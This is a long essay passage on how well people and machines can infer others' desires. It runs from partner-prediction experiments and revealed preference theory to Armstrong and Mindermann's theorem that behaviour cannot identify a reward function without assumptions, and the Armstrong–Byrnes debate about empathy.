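In a final experiment, the researchers recruited 104 couples and asked one partner in each to predict the other's responses to 20 opinion statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some of those predicting could use any method. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a separate room.

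| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 14.8 |

When predictors asked about every statement, their matches rose from 4.9 to 8.6, and the correlation between their predictions and the answers rose from 0.50 to 0.81. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so knowing that someone wants to live in Paris didn't help predict her views on the police. In ordinary life, knowing one of a person's answers often helps in predicting others.

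People who had just heard all the answers matched fewer than half of them, but they had heard them in words and had to turn phrases like "I mostly agree" into numbers on a seven-point scale. This is a good reason not to read any of these hit rates as the share of desires that people understand.

Predictors also had little idea how much asking had helped them. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.6, and those who had used any method rated theirs at 7.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone deciding whether to ask a partner or guess therefore can't rely on how sure they feel about their guess. Asking isn't always possible, such as when relatives must decide for an unconscious patient.

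### What counts as the right answer

All these studies treat the person's own report as the truth. That is reasonable, since Nora is the best source on whether she wants tea. But people's reports change, and a prediction can then be marked wrong for reasons that have little to do with the predictor's judgement.

Scheibehenne and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same items again six to eight weeks later. People gave the same rating only 53.1 per cent of the time. Compared with that, their partners' accuracy of 40.2 per cent seems better, but their partners' confidence seems worse, since partners claimed to predict people's ratings more often than people could repeat them. Unstable ratings don't explain most of the errors, however, because partners were still right only 45.5 per cent of the time on items that people rated the same way both times.

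How much people say they want something can depend on numbers that have nothing to do with how much they want it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the upper half named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than those in the lower half.

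The students were much more consistent about which product they wanted more. Nearly all of them would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. So the experiment casts doubt on the amounts people report, but little doubt on how they rank products. The effect on amounts may also be less general than it first appeared, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects when they tried the same manipulation on ordinary goods.

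Choice blindness is more troubling, because it means people can misreport which option they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket shoppers choosing between jams and teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

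Suppose a friend correctly predicted that a shopper would prefer the blackcurrant jam. If researchers scored his prediction against what she said after the swap, they would mark it wrong. The experiments give good reason to distrust people's explanations of what they chose. They are weaker evidence that people have no preferences, because many of the choices were between things that a person might like about equally. The repeated ratings are consistent with this, since people repeated their strong likes and dislikes 59 per cent of the time and their mild ones 49 per cent. Partners were also better at predicting the strong ones.

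For some traits, researchers can check people's reports about themselves against something else. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, examined whether other people know someone's daily behaviour as well as that person does. Manis (2022), in *Love isn't blind*, reports a study suggesting that romantic partners judge each other's abilities about as accurately as people judge their own. Desires are harder to check than abilities because no test measures them independently of anyone's opinion. What a person does is evidence of what she wants, but someone has to interpret it. Janet, for example, stayed at home while craving a mango. The best anyone can do is check whether what she says, what she does when nothing stands in her way, and how pleased she is afterwards all agree. When they disagree, it may be unclear whether the observer was wrong about what she wanted.

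### The easy cases nobody tests

A reader could object that these studies choose judgements people are likely to get wrong. Scheibehenne and colleagues chose uncommon items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't rely on remembering their partner's opinion of them. Researchers have little reason to ask whether your husband would like his coat back when he leaves a restaurant, because everyone would get it right and the question couldn't separate good judges from bad ones. Farnam Street quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "Commonsense psychology works so well, it disappears," which fits easy judgements like this one.

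The objection is right about average accuracy. Suppose someone makes 1,000 judgements about what others want, and gets 99 per cent of the 950 easy ones right. If she gets only 40 per cent of the other 50 right, her overall accuracy is still 96 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions, because there is no list of all the judgements people make from which to draw a fair sample. Biesanz's team make a similar point about personality. Most people are similar to most others, and nearly everyone would rather be friendly than quarrelsome, so a judge who assumes that a stranger is typical will usually be right.

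People may also be more accurate about the things that help a relationship to work. Gill and Swann (2004) argue in *On What It Means to Know Someone* that people achieve this "pragmatic accuracy". The couples who did best on food and worst on kitchen designs fit this idea, since a couple eats together every day but may never buy a kitchen.

The objection is less convincing as an excuse for the overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that early critics blamed overconfidence on obscure questions, but that Dunning and colleagues also found it with more commonplace ones. People aren't overconfident about everything, however. Participants were underconfident in Eyal and colleagues' first fifteen experiments, which used tests such as reading emotions from faces, but greatly overestimated themselves when predicting preferences and opinions.

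People are still estimating what others want, rather than deducing it, in the easy cases they get right. The man leaving the restaurant almost certainly wants his coat, but he may have decided to leave it for a friend who is still at the table. His wife is right to hand it to him because such exceptions are rare and he can hand it back.

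## What can be strictly deduced from behaviour

The wife who hands her husband his coat could turn her estimate into a deduction by adding a premise, for example that he always wants his coat when he leaves a restaurant. Economists have likewise worked out premises that let an observer deduce preferences from choices. Armstrong's claim about behaviour concerns what an observer can deduce without such premises.

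### From choices to preferences

Suppose Nora never picks an option when she prefers another available one. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, we can deduce that she doesn't prefer coffee, but not that she prefers tea, since she might like both equally.

This inference is the core of revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that grew out of Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choice. Here, though, a preference is something Nora has before she chooses, so the premise that she picks what she prefers could be false. Economists can partly test that premise. Someone who always picks her favourite from a fixed ranking with no ties would never take tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. If Nora does, an observer can deduce that she wasn't always picking her favourite from any such ranking.

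The test also works on shopping. One week a pot of tea costs £1 and a slice of cake £2, and Nora buys one pot and four slices for £9. She could have bought four pots and one slice for £6. The next week tea costs £2 and cake £1, and she buys four pots and one slice for £9, when one pot and four slices would have cost £6. If she always buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford, and would always like more of either item, she must strictly prefer each basket to the other. That is impossible, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Perhaps her tastes changed, or she was shopping for somebody else, but the test can't show which. Conversely, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no such contradiction, even through a chain of several baskets, then some ranking exists on which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

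Passing the test shows that Nora's choices could have come from a fixed ranking, but not that they did, or whether she was choosing the drinks she liked most or least. If she always took the drink she liked least, her choices would never form a cycle either, and an observer who assumed she was taking her favourite would get her whole ranking backwards.

People with sensible desires can also fail the test. Suppose a polite guest doesn't want to take the biggest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when only a small and a medium one are left, but the medium slice when there is a large one too. If the observer records only the sizes, she seems to prefer small to medium in the first case and medium to small in the second. Her choices make sense once he also records whether each slice is the biggest one left. But he has to know something about what matters to her before he can describe the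 options that way and apply the test.

The analyst has a similar problem if the person doesn't look closely at all the options. Economists have a version of the test for people who find attention effortful. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), this version is of little use when the analyst knows neither what the person values nor how much effort attention takes her, because arbitrary combinations of the two can pass.

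The premise that people act rationally can fail in ways that matter to companies. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes an experiment that compared people's clicks on links with human ratings. Some clicks came from users who were having trouble finding what they wanted. A company that deduced preferences from clicks would conclude that these users liked the page, and might make more pages like it. The deduction would be valid, but its conclusion would be no more certain than the premise that people click on what they like.

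### Alice's call

Even perfectly rational people act on beliefs as well as desires, which further limits what an observer can deduce. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds are against that, but he has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, which would give him the pot, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

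She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens.

| | Thinks she is ahead | Thinks she is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win it | Folds | Calls |

If Alice is rational, her call rules out two of the four combinations. An observer can deduce that she either wants the money and thinks she is ahead, or does neither, but he can't deduce which.

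He can still estimate. Suppose he starts out 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the money and, independently, 80 per cent sure that she thinks she is ahead. The prior probability that she wants the money and thinks she is ahead is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the prior probability that she wants Bob and thinks she is behind is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Her call rules out the other two combinations, so the probability that she wants the money rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or 97 per cent. If he has no idea what she thinks of her hand, the two priors are 0.45 and 0.05, so the probability stays at 90 per cent and he learns nothing from her call about what she wants.

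More evidence may not settle what Alice wanted. She may have played hard all evening because she wanted money, or because Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. If asked, she has reasons to lie about her poker strategy and about being attracted to Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice people could probably tell what she wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they add that anyone who did so would already be making many assumptions about her.

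They also consider looking inside her head, and write two short programs that could each produce the call. One works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other works it out from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Anyone who read the second program would conclude that Alice wanted to lose, provided the names in it meant what they seemed to mean. Neuroscientists would have a harder time because the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

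Even a fully understood program can leave open what a machine wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early version of the argument, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might override what the machine wants, release it from a constraint or change its desires, and the program fits all three descriptions. One commenter objected that the machine has no values, no more than a retractable pen does. The objection seems right about the machine, but people do have desires, and their behaviour can change in similarly ambiguous ways. A man who stops going to church after he moves away from his parents may have lost the desire to go, or may never have had it.

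### Any desire fits any behaviour

The deduction about Alice needed the premise that she was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an observer can deduce without that premise.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person in three parts. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation. Her reward function, R, represents her desires by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy. It includes all her biases and mistakes, so it need not be rational. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her policy if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those desires who made decisions in that way would do exactly what she does.

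The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy already, which makes his task as easy as possible. He knows what she would do in every situation, including those that will never arise. Since speech is a kind of behaviour, the policy can include what she would say if he asked her what she wanted.

The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof takes one line: a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives is compatible with all of them. An observer therefore can't rule out any reward function from the policy alone, or even deduce that someone who runs from a fire doesn't want to be burned.

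The equation p(R) = π has two unknowns, p and R. If all you know about two numbers is that their product is 12, the first could be anything except zero, because some second number will always give that product. Similarly, the observer can reject every pair of p and R that doesn't fit π, but he learns nothing about the reward function R on its own.

For a small example, suppose Nora has a tin of tea and a tin of coffee. When the labels are right, she makes tea. When someone has swapped the labels, she makes coffee. That is her entire policy, and each of these pairs is compatible with it:

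| Pair | Her reward function | Her planner | What a helper should make her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Trusts the labels and goes for the higher number | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows this policy whatever the numbers are | Either |
| Greedy | 1 for whichever drink she makes, 0 for the other | Takes the drink with the higher number | Whatever she would have made |
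| Anti-greedy | −1 for whichever drink she makes, 0 for the other | Takes the drink with the lower number | Whatever she would not have made |
| Reversed | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Trusts the labels and goes for the lower number | Coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each copies Nora's behaviour into the planner or the reward function and adds almost nothing. Under the greedy pair, for instance, she never makes a mistake, because she wanted coffee on exactly the days when someone had swapped the labels.

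The reversed pair is more worrying because it keeps everything sensible about the first pair, including the fact that the labels fool her, but reverses her desires. Every sensible pair (p, R) has a reversed partner (−p, −R). If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel, as they did for the person who always took the drink she liked least.

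### Whether a preference for simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, won't single out the sensible pair, even though many people will feel that this pair is obviously right and the others are silly. Scientists usually use the principle to reject silly theories that fit all their data.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, its Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Start with any compatible pair. A few extra lines of code will run the planner on the reward function and produce the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. Now start with the policy. A few more lines will turn it into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the program gives 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to the rest, then adds a planner that looks for the highest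 number. Putting the two steps together gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the added code. A sensible pair can be simpler than a degenerate one, but by no more than c. The reversed pair is also within c of the original, because getting from one to the other takes only two minus signs.

This result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the sensible pair and every other pair needed an enormously long program, which would make the sensible pair by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the added code is short. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Still, the invented language would favour the sensible pair only because its designer already knew which pair that was.

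A pair can also be *nearly* the simplest without being the one that Occam's razor selects. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour it over each of them by about a million to one. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one referee raised a related problem with the draft, which was that the constant might be large, and then a huge number of pairs would count as among the simplest.

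So to show that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that reasonable pairs, meaning those that agree with human judgements about who is being rational, are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. They conjecture this but haven't proved it, and they give several reasons. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds, so choosing one set of judgements takes extra information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate desires from mistakes without finding one.

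These reasons are weaker than they look. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is very complex too. If people have something like desires, plus some systematic ways of getting them wrong, the shortest program for Nora's policy might contain a sensible pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because describing them requires describing the policy first. The argument may also rule out too much, since it could be made against simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and they could write a degenerate theory in which the only law is that everything happens exactly as it does. Few of them would give up on simplicity because such a theory is possible.

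Defenders of the conjecture can fairly reply that the sensible pair contains a complicated list of Nora's mistakes as well as her policy, while the greedy pair's list is empty. The sensible pair must therefore be longer unless some short program can work out the list from the policy, and nobody has found such a program. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any theory that predicts them, but a helper has to know which part of a person's behaviour expresses her desires, and every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour.

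Gorman and Armstrong express this in terms of information as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures uncertainty. Similarly, if Alice's four combinations of belief and desire were equally likely, the observer would need two yes-or-no answers to identify the right one, but he learns only one from her call. This shows that the policy π doesn't determine the pair (R, p), but it doesn't settle the conjecture, because the sensible pair may not need a longer program than its rivals.

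The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It may be a few bits longer or shorter than the original, but which is shorter may depend on whether the language takes fewer bits to express a search for the highest number or the lowest, and that has nothing to do with what Nora wants.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, at least if the planner can read the code of the reward function. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a new pair that uses the indifferent method in half of all situations and the greedy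 method in the other half.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose that a machine has to act for someone and can't rule out any reward function. Regret measures how much worse the machine does than it could have done:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the machine's own policy, V(π, R) is the total reward that it can expect to achieve for the person if her reward function is R, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) a proof that, for every policy π,

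max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function. Suppose a machine must make someone either tea or coffee, and each drink has a reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the machine makes a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always makes tea could have a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin when one drink is worth 1 and the other −1, its expected reward is 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, which is half the maximum and the lowest any policy can guarantee.

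This bound covers the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that the person gets 1 from tea and −1 from coffee, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the reverse. Making tea then has an expected regret of only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The bound shows that behaviour alone can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't show that acting on a good estimate usually goes badly. The bound also isn't new to this paper. The referee who worried about the constant regarded the bound as essentially Everitt and colleagues' result, and thought the work on simplicity was the real contribution.

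### Ambiguities that are easier to live with

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, knew long before this theorem that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Amin and Singh (2016) divided this ambiguity into two kinds, both of which arise even if the person is perfectly rational.

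One kind is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which action is best. Nora should have tea whether tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, or tea 20 and coffee 10. This is the arbitrary scale in Veedrac's comparison with temperature, and we can find out what she prefers without removing it.

The other kind of ambiguity comes from watching someone in too few settings. A woman who always goes to the far café may want its tea or enjoy the walk. If the cafés swapped places, a rational tea drinker would start going to the near one, and a rational walker would still go to the far one. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by seeing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments. But new environments can't distinguish Nora's sensible pair from its reversed partner, because both predict what she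 does in every environment.

Later work makes the role of the environment more precise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what an observer can recover from one environment with unlimited data, if he knows how actions lead from one state to another, how much the person discounts the future, and that she chooses almost optimally, with some randomness. He still can't tell R from any reward function of the form

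R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × E[Φ(s′)]

where s is the present state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, E means the expected value, β is the discount on future rewards, and Φ assigns any number you like to each state. The extra terms work like a deposit. When the person leaves a state, she pays the Φ she can expect in the next state, adjusted for the discount, and she gets Φ back when she arrives there. Over a whole sequence of states these payments cancel out except for the Φ she receives in the first state, which is the same whatever she does, so they can't affect her choices.

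As a result, an observer may be unable to tell whether someone enjoys what she is doing now or is doing it for what comes later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of people who pay to read fiction one episode at a time. A reader might enjoy the current episode or put up with it to find out how the story ends. The researchers separated the two by assuming that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise uses a normalisation, a rule for selecting one reward function from all those that fit the behaviour. Such a rule gives a unique answer, but that answer describes what the reader wants only if the assumption behind the rule is true.

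A mistake in inferring a reward function may do no harm until the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward function from city traffic. If the method confuses what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but fail on country roads. They conclude that researchers can't uniquely recover rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions that are hard to check.

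With such assumptions, these methods can work well. In one project that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have also fitted models to the control group in a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treated group would behave. These successes are good evidence that the fitted models capture something stable about people's choices, but they don't rule out the reversed versions of the same models, which would have made identical predictions.

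Inferring people's desires from how they compare outcomes still requires an assumption about how their answers relate to what they want. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers people who watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. Most earlier work assumed that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because the crash comes after the clip ends, but most people would probably prefer the second.

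Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge each clip of behaviour by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. They proved that if people answer this way, unlimited answers are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people instead judge by total reward, even unlimited answers may not be enough under several conditions. The new model also predicted real people's answers better than the total-reward model did. But the proof applies only to people who answer as the new model assumes, so what an observer can deduce still depends on an assumption about how desires lead to answers.

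Sometimes an observer can deduce only a range, not an exact answer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well someone could predict an AI system's behaviour in a new setting after watching it in a familiar one. They assumed that the system chooses whatever it believes will best achieve its goals, and that observers can see the outcomes it is trying to achieve. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does to its usual patients. It then encounters patients who are also taking another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a constant level.

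The system could hold either of two beliefs about how the treatments work that fit everything the observers have seen, but one favours the first treatment for these patients and the other favours the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observers can deduce only that the system thinks the second treatment is between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, so they can't tell which it will choose. In other cases the whole range is above or below zero, and observers can be certain which option the system will avoid, as long as the assumptions hold.

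### Why estimates need assumptions too

Saying that people only estimate each other's desires doesn't answer the theorem, and Bayes' rule shows why.

Take two compatible pairs, (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂). Each predicts the whole policy perfectly, so the probability of seeing that policy is 1 given either pair. The likelihoods cancel, which leaves

P(p₁, R₁ | π) ÷ P(p₂, R₂ | π) = P(p₁, R₁) ÷ P(p₂, R₂)

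The posterior odds equal the prior odds. If an observer thought the sensible pair was a thousand times more probable than the reversed one before he met Nora, he should still think so after learning everything she would ever do. The result also holds for people who act somewhat randomly, as long as each action has the same probability under both pairs.

Watching people is still useful. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that Nora is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that there is a 99 per cent chance she goes for what she wants and a 1 per cent chance she goes for what she doesn't want. If he then sees her choose tea, two possibilities remain. Either she prefers tea and goes for what she wants, which had a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, or she prefers coffee and goes for what she doesn't want, which had a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. After a single choice,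 the probability that she prefers tea has risen from 50 to 99 per cent.

He learned that much only because he already believed that she acts to get what she wants. If he had thought it equally likely that she does the opposite, both remaining possibilities would have a prior of 0.25, and the probability that she prefers tea would still be 50 per cent. The earlier estimates about the woman who walks to the far café also relied on a belief about how desires lead to actions, because the observer assumed that a tea drinker had a 90 per cent chance of making the trip.

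He can't get this belief just by asking Nora whether she goes for what she wants. Her answer is more behaviour, and the reversed pair predicts it too. He could look for evidence outside her behaviour, such as in her brain or in human evolution, but he would need assumptions to interpret that as well. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss treating people's apparent mistakes as rational in the environments where their ancestors lived. They object that this would assume people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for, and people's goals are different.

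Armstrong is therefore right that an observer who makes no assumptions can't estimate what somebody wants, let alone deduce it. But the observer may need to assume very little. In the calculation, one strong belief about how people generally act on their desires was enough to make a single cup of tea good evidence of what Nora wanted.

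## The shared assumptions that make others readable

Armstrong thinks nearly everyone has roughly the same mental machinery for reading other people, and that this machinery supplies observers' assumptions about others. This is his answer to critics who point out that humans estimate each other's preferences all the time.

He describes it as two modules. The empathy module, E, takes in a person's behaviour and produces a judgement of what she wants and how rational she is. The prediction module, P, uses that judgement to forecast what she will do. Evolution is lazy, as he puts it, so the modules differ little from one person to the next. If Hal and Jo both watch Kay, then

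E of Hal (Kay's behaviour) ≈ E of Jo (Kay's behaviour) ≈ E of Kay (Kay's behaviour and her own thoughts)

This would explain why Hal and Jo usually agree with each other, and with Kay, about what Kay wants. Their forecasts work because the two modules evolved together. Hal and Jo started with assumptions, so Armstrong can accept everything the critics observe and still keep his theorem.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong expresses the shared way humans interpret each other as a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about someone's values or rationality that observation alone can't supply. He assumes that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they actually are. We rely on this when we say that a drunk man is worse at carrying out long-term plans, or that a friend who tells us an intimate secret probably trusts us. We also rely on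 it to call some behaviour a mistake. Business students offered more for wine when their social security numbers ended in high digits. They could, in principle, have wanted the wine more for that reason, but Armstrong agrees that such a preference makes no sense if we think of the person as human.

"Informative" is a modest claim, compatible with all the mistakes that couples make about each other's tastes. Agreement between observers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hal and Jo might agree about Kay because they share a fault, just as two thermometers from the same faulty batch will agree. Kay's own agreement is better evidence, because she knows things about her thinking that they don't, but she interprets herself with the same kind of mental machinery and may share their fault.

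The appeal to evolution has a weakness too. The philosopher Armin Schulz objects to a similar argument, that people's desires must be comparable because all humans belong to one species. He argues that cultural learning was crucial to how human minds evolved, so we can't conclude that evolution made us psychologically alike. Hal and Jo may read Kay the same way because they grew up in the same town, rather than because they share an evolved psychology.

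### Motives in the weather

Armstrong says he has struggled to convince people that they would fail to read each other without an empathy module, because it is hard to imagine lacking one. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* he therefore points to the opposite error, in which people attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. If we could weaken the module, we would make fewer of these mistakes but more mistakes about actual humans. He infers that the module is a product of human evolution and not of pure logic. Aliens would have a different one, so we would misread each other however much information each side had.

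The evidence supports part of this claim. People see motives where there are none, so the impression that something has a motive doesn't prove that it does. But someone who had learned to read minds entirely from experience might also attribute motives to thunderstorms. People can also correct the error. One commenter notes that we stop treating a natural process as an agent as we discover the mechanical rules behind it.

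Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks people partly choose whether to empathise. A torturer finds empathy painful and learns to stop feeling it, while a child playing with a teddy bear enjoys it and continues. Yet a prison guard who feels nothing for the prisoners can still see that one of them is trying to escape. If Byrnes is right, people can recognise desires without much of the mental machinery Armstrong describes. Armstrong replies that people who dehumanise a group also get facts about it wrong, for example by imagining that its members all act together and are openly evil.

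He worries most about unfamiliar cases, because he thinks the modules work well only in typical situations, though he counts a surprising amount as typical. He considers the *Star Trek* universe more typical than seventh-century China, because *Star Trek*'s aliens are slight variations on modern humans, while the Chinese of that time thought very differently about hierarchy and good behaviour. Humans who redesigned their own minds would be much further from typical, and so would many possible AIs.

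Armstrong imagines an alien who studies humans and wrongly concludes that, like her own species, they are sincere when they speak in public and under strong emotion. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them, so their behaviour fits the praise better than the mockery. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because it was calm and private. She may even say she agrees, since she regards private agreement as mere politeness.

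One reader suggested that the alien in Armstrong's story could test her theory on facts that people have a motive to lie about. That would be a sensible experiment, but Armstrong answers that human psychologists begin such experiments with a human theory of mind. His story shows how a wrong assumption can explain away the evidence against it, but not that a real alien would fail to correct it. He separates the strong claim that she could never learn from the weaker claim that she couldn't learn in a reasonable time.

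### Behaviour, code and labels

A machine might one day have more information about a person than the alien could observe. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation. *White-box* access also reveals the algorithm inside, but without labelling its parts. With *structured white-box* access, the observer also knows what the parts mean, such as which one holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which picks the action. Armstrong thinks humans have a mixture. We see each other's behaviour, and our theory of mind adds some of the labels, such as "fear" for someone who freezes on a stage.

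Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide when choosing between them. He thinks it fails when an observer already has the algorithm and needs to label its parts. A diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't stop anyone from calling a box "tuna". Even if we require the arrows to run from beliefs and preferences to the part that picks actions, an observer could shrink the belief and preference boxes to mere pipes and call everything else the action picker. This labelling is simpler than the sensible one because nobody has to say where the real boundaries lie. It matches the indifferent account of Nora, in which her desires don't affect what she does.

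Armstrong's remedy is to make more assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences often come with a personal crisis. He doesn't know how many such assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, it can work out the rest from a few. In his pessimistic one, people's beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled together that even a long list of examples won't separate them.

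A commenter was optimistic that even an observer with no human instincts might find the idea of wanting useful. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, every player starts heading the other way, and anyone who has separated what the teams want from how they play can describe the change in a sentence. Armstrong agreed that this deserved testing, but warned that a division humans find simple might not be simple for a mind unlike ours. The example also doesn't rule out the reversed account, because teams that wanted to lose and always did the opposite of what they wanted would switch ends too.

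### Whether wanting is like a doorknob

Byrnes doubts that anyone needs special machinery to learn what "wanting" means. We learn "doorknob" by hearing the word in several situations and noticing what they have in common. He thinks people could learn "motivation" from ten clear examples, and so could aliens, provided they modelled the world roughly as we do. One of his examples is that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X.

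Armstrong replies that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations we put on agents. He argues this in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he compares empathy with belief in gods. "Thor is angry" is a far more complicated theory of lightning than electromagnetism, but it comes more easily to creatures who already have the machinery for anger.

Byrnes answers with a story about a new factory worker. On his first day, a colleague looks at the Big Machine, says "it's flooping again" and whacks it. After seeing this many times, the worker learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and often has a loose belt. He ends up with a usable concept, though sometimes neither he nor his colleague could say whether the machine was flooping. Byrnes thinks an alien could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually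 "wants". He doesn't think this contradicts the theorem, which concerns fitting people's behaviour to a planner and a reward function. His learner would build a model of people without using either idea, then attach the word "want" to whatever the labelled examples had in common.

I think Byrnes is right that labels can break the tie. If a teacher describes a hundred scenes and says Nora wants tea whenever she puts the kettle on and smiles, the learner has no reason to conclude that she wants to avoid tea. But the labels are human judgements about desire, and Armstrong also says that somebody has to add such judgements explicitly because observation won't provide them. So they largely agree about what a machine needs, but disagree about whether the teacher is reporting facts or passing on a way of looking at people.

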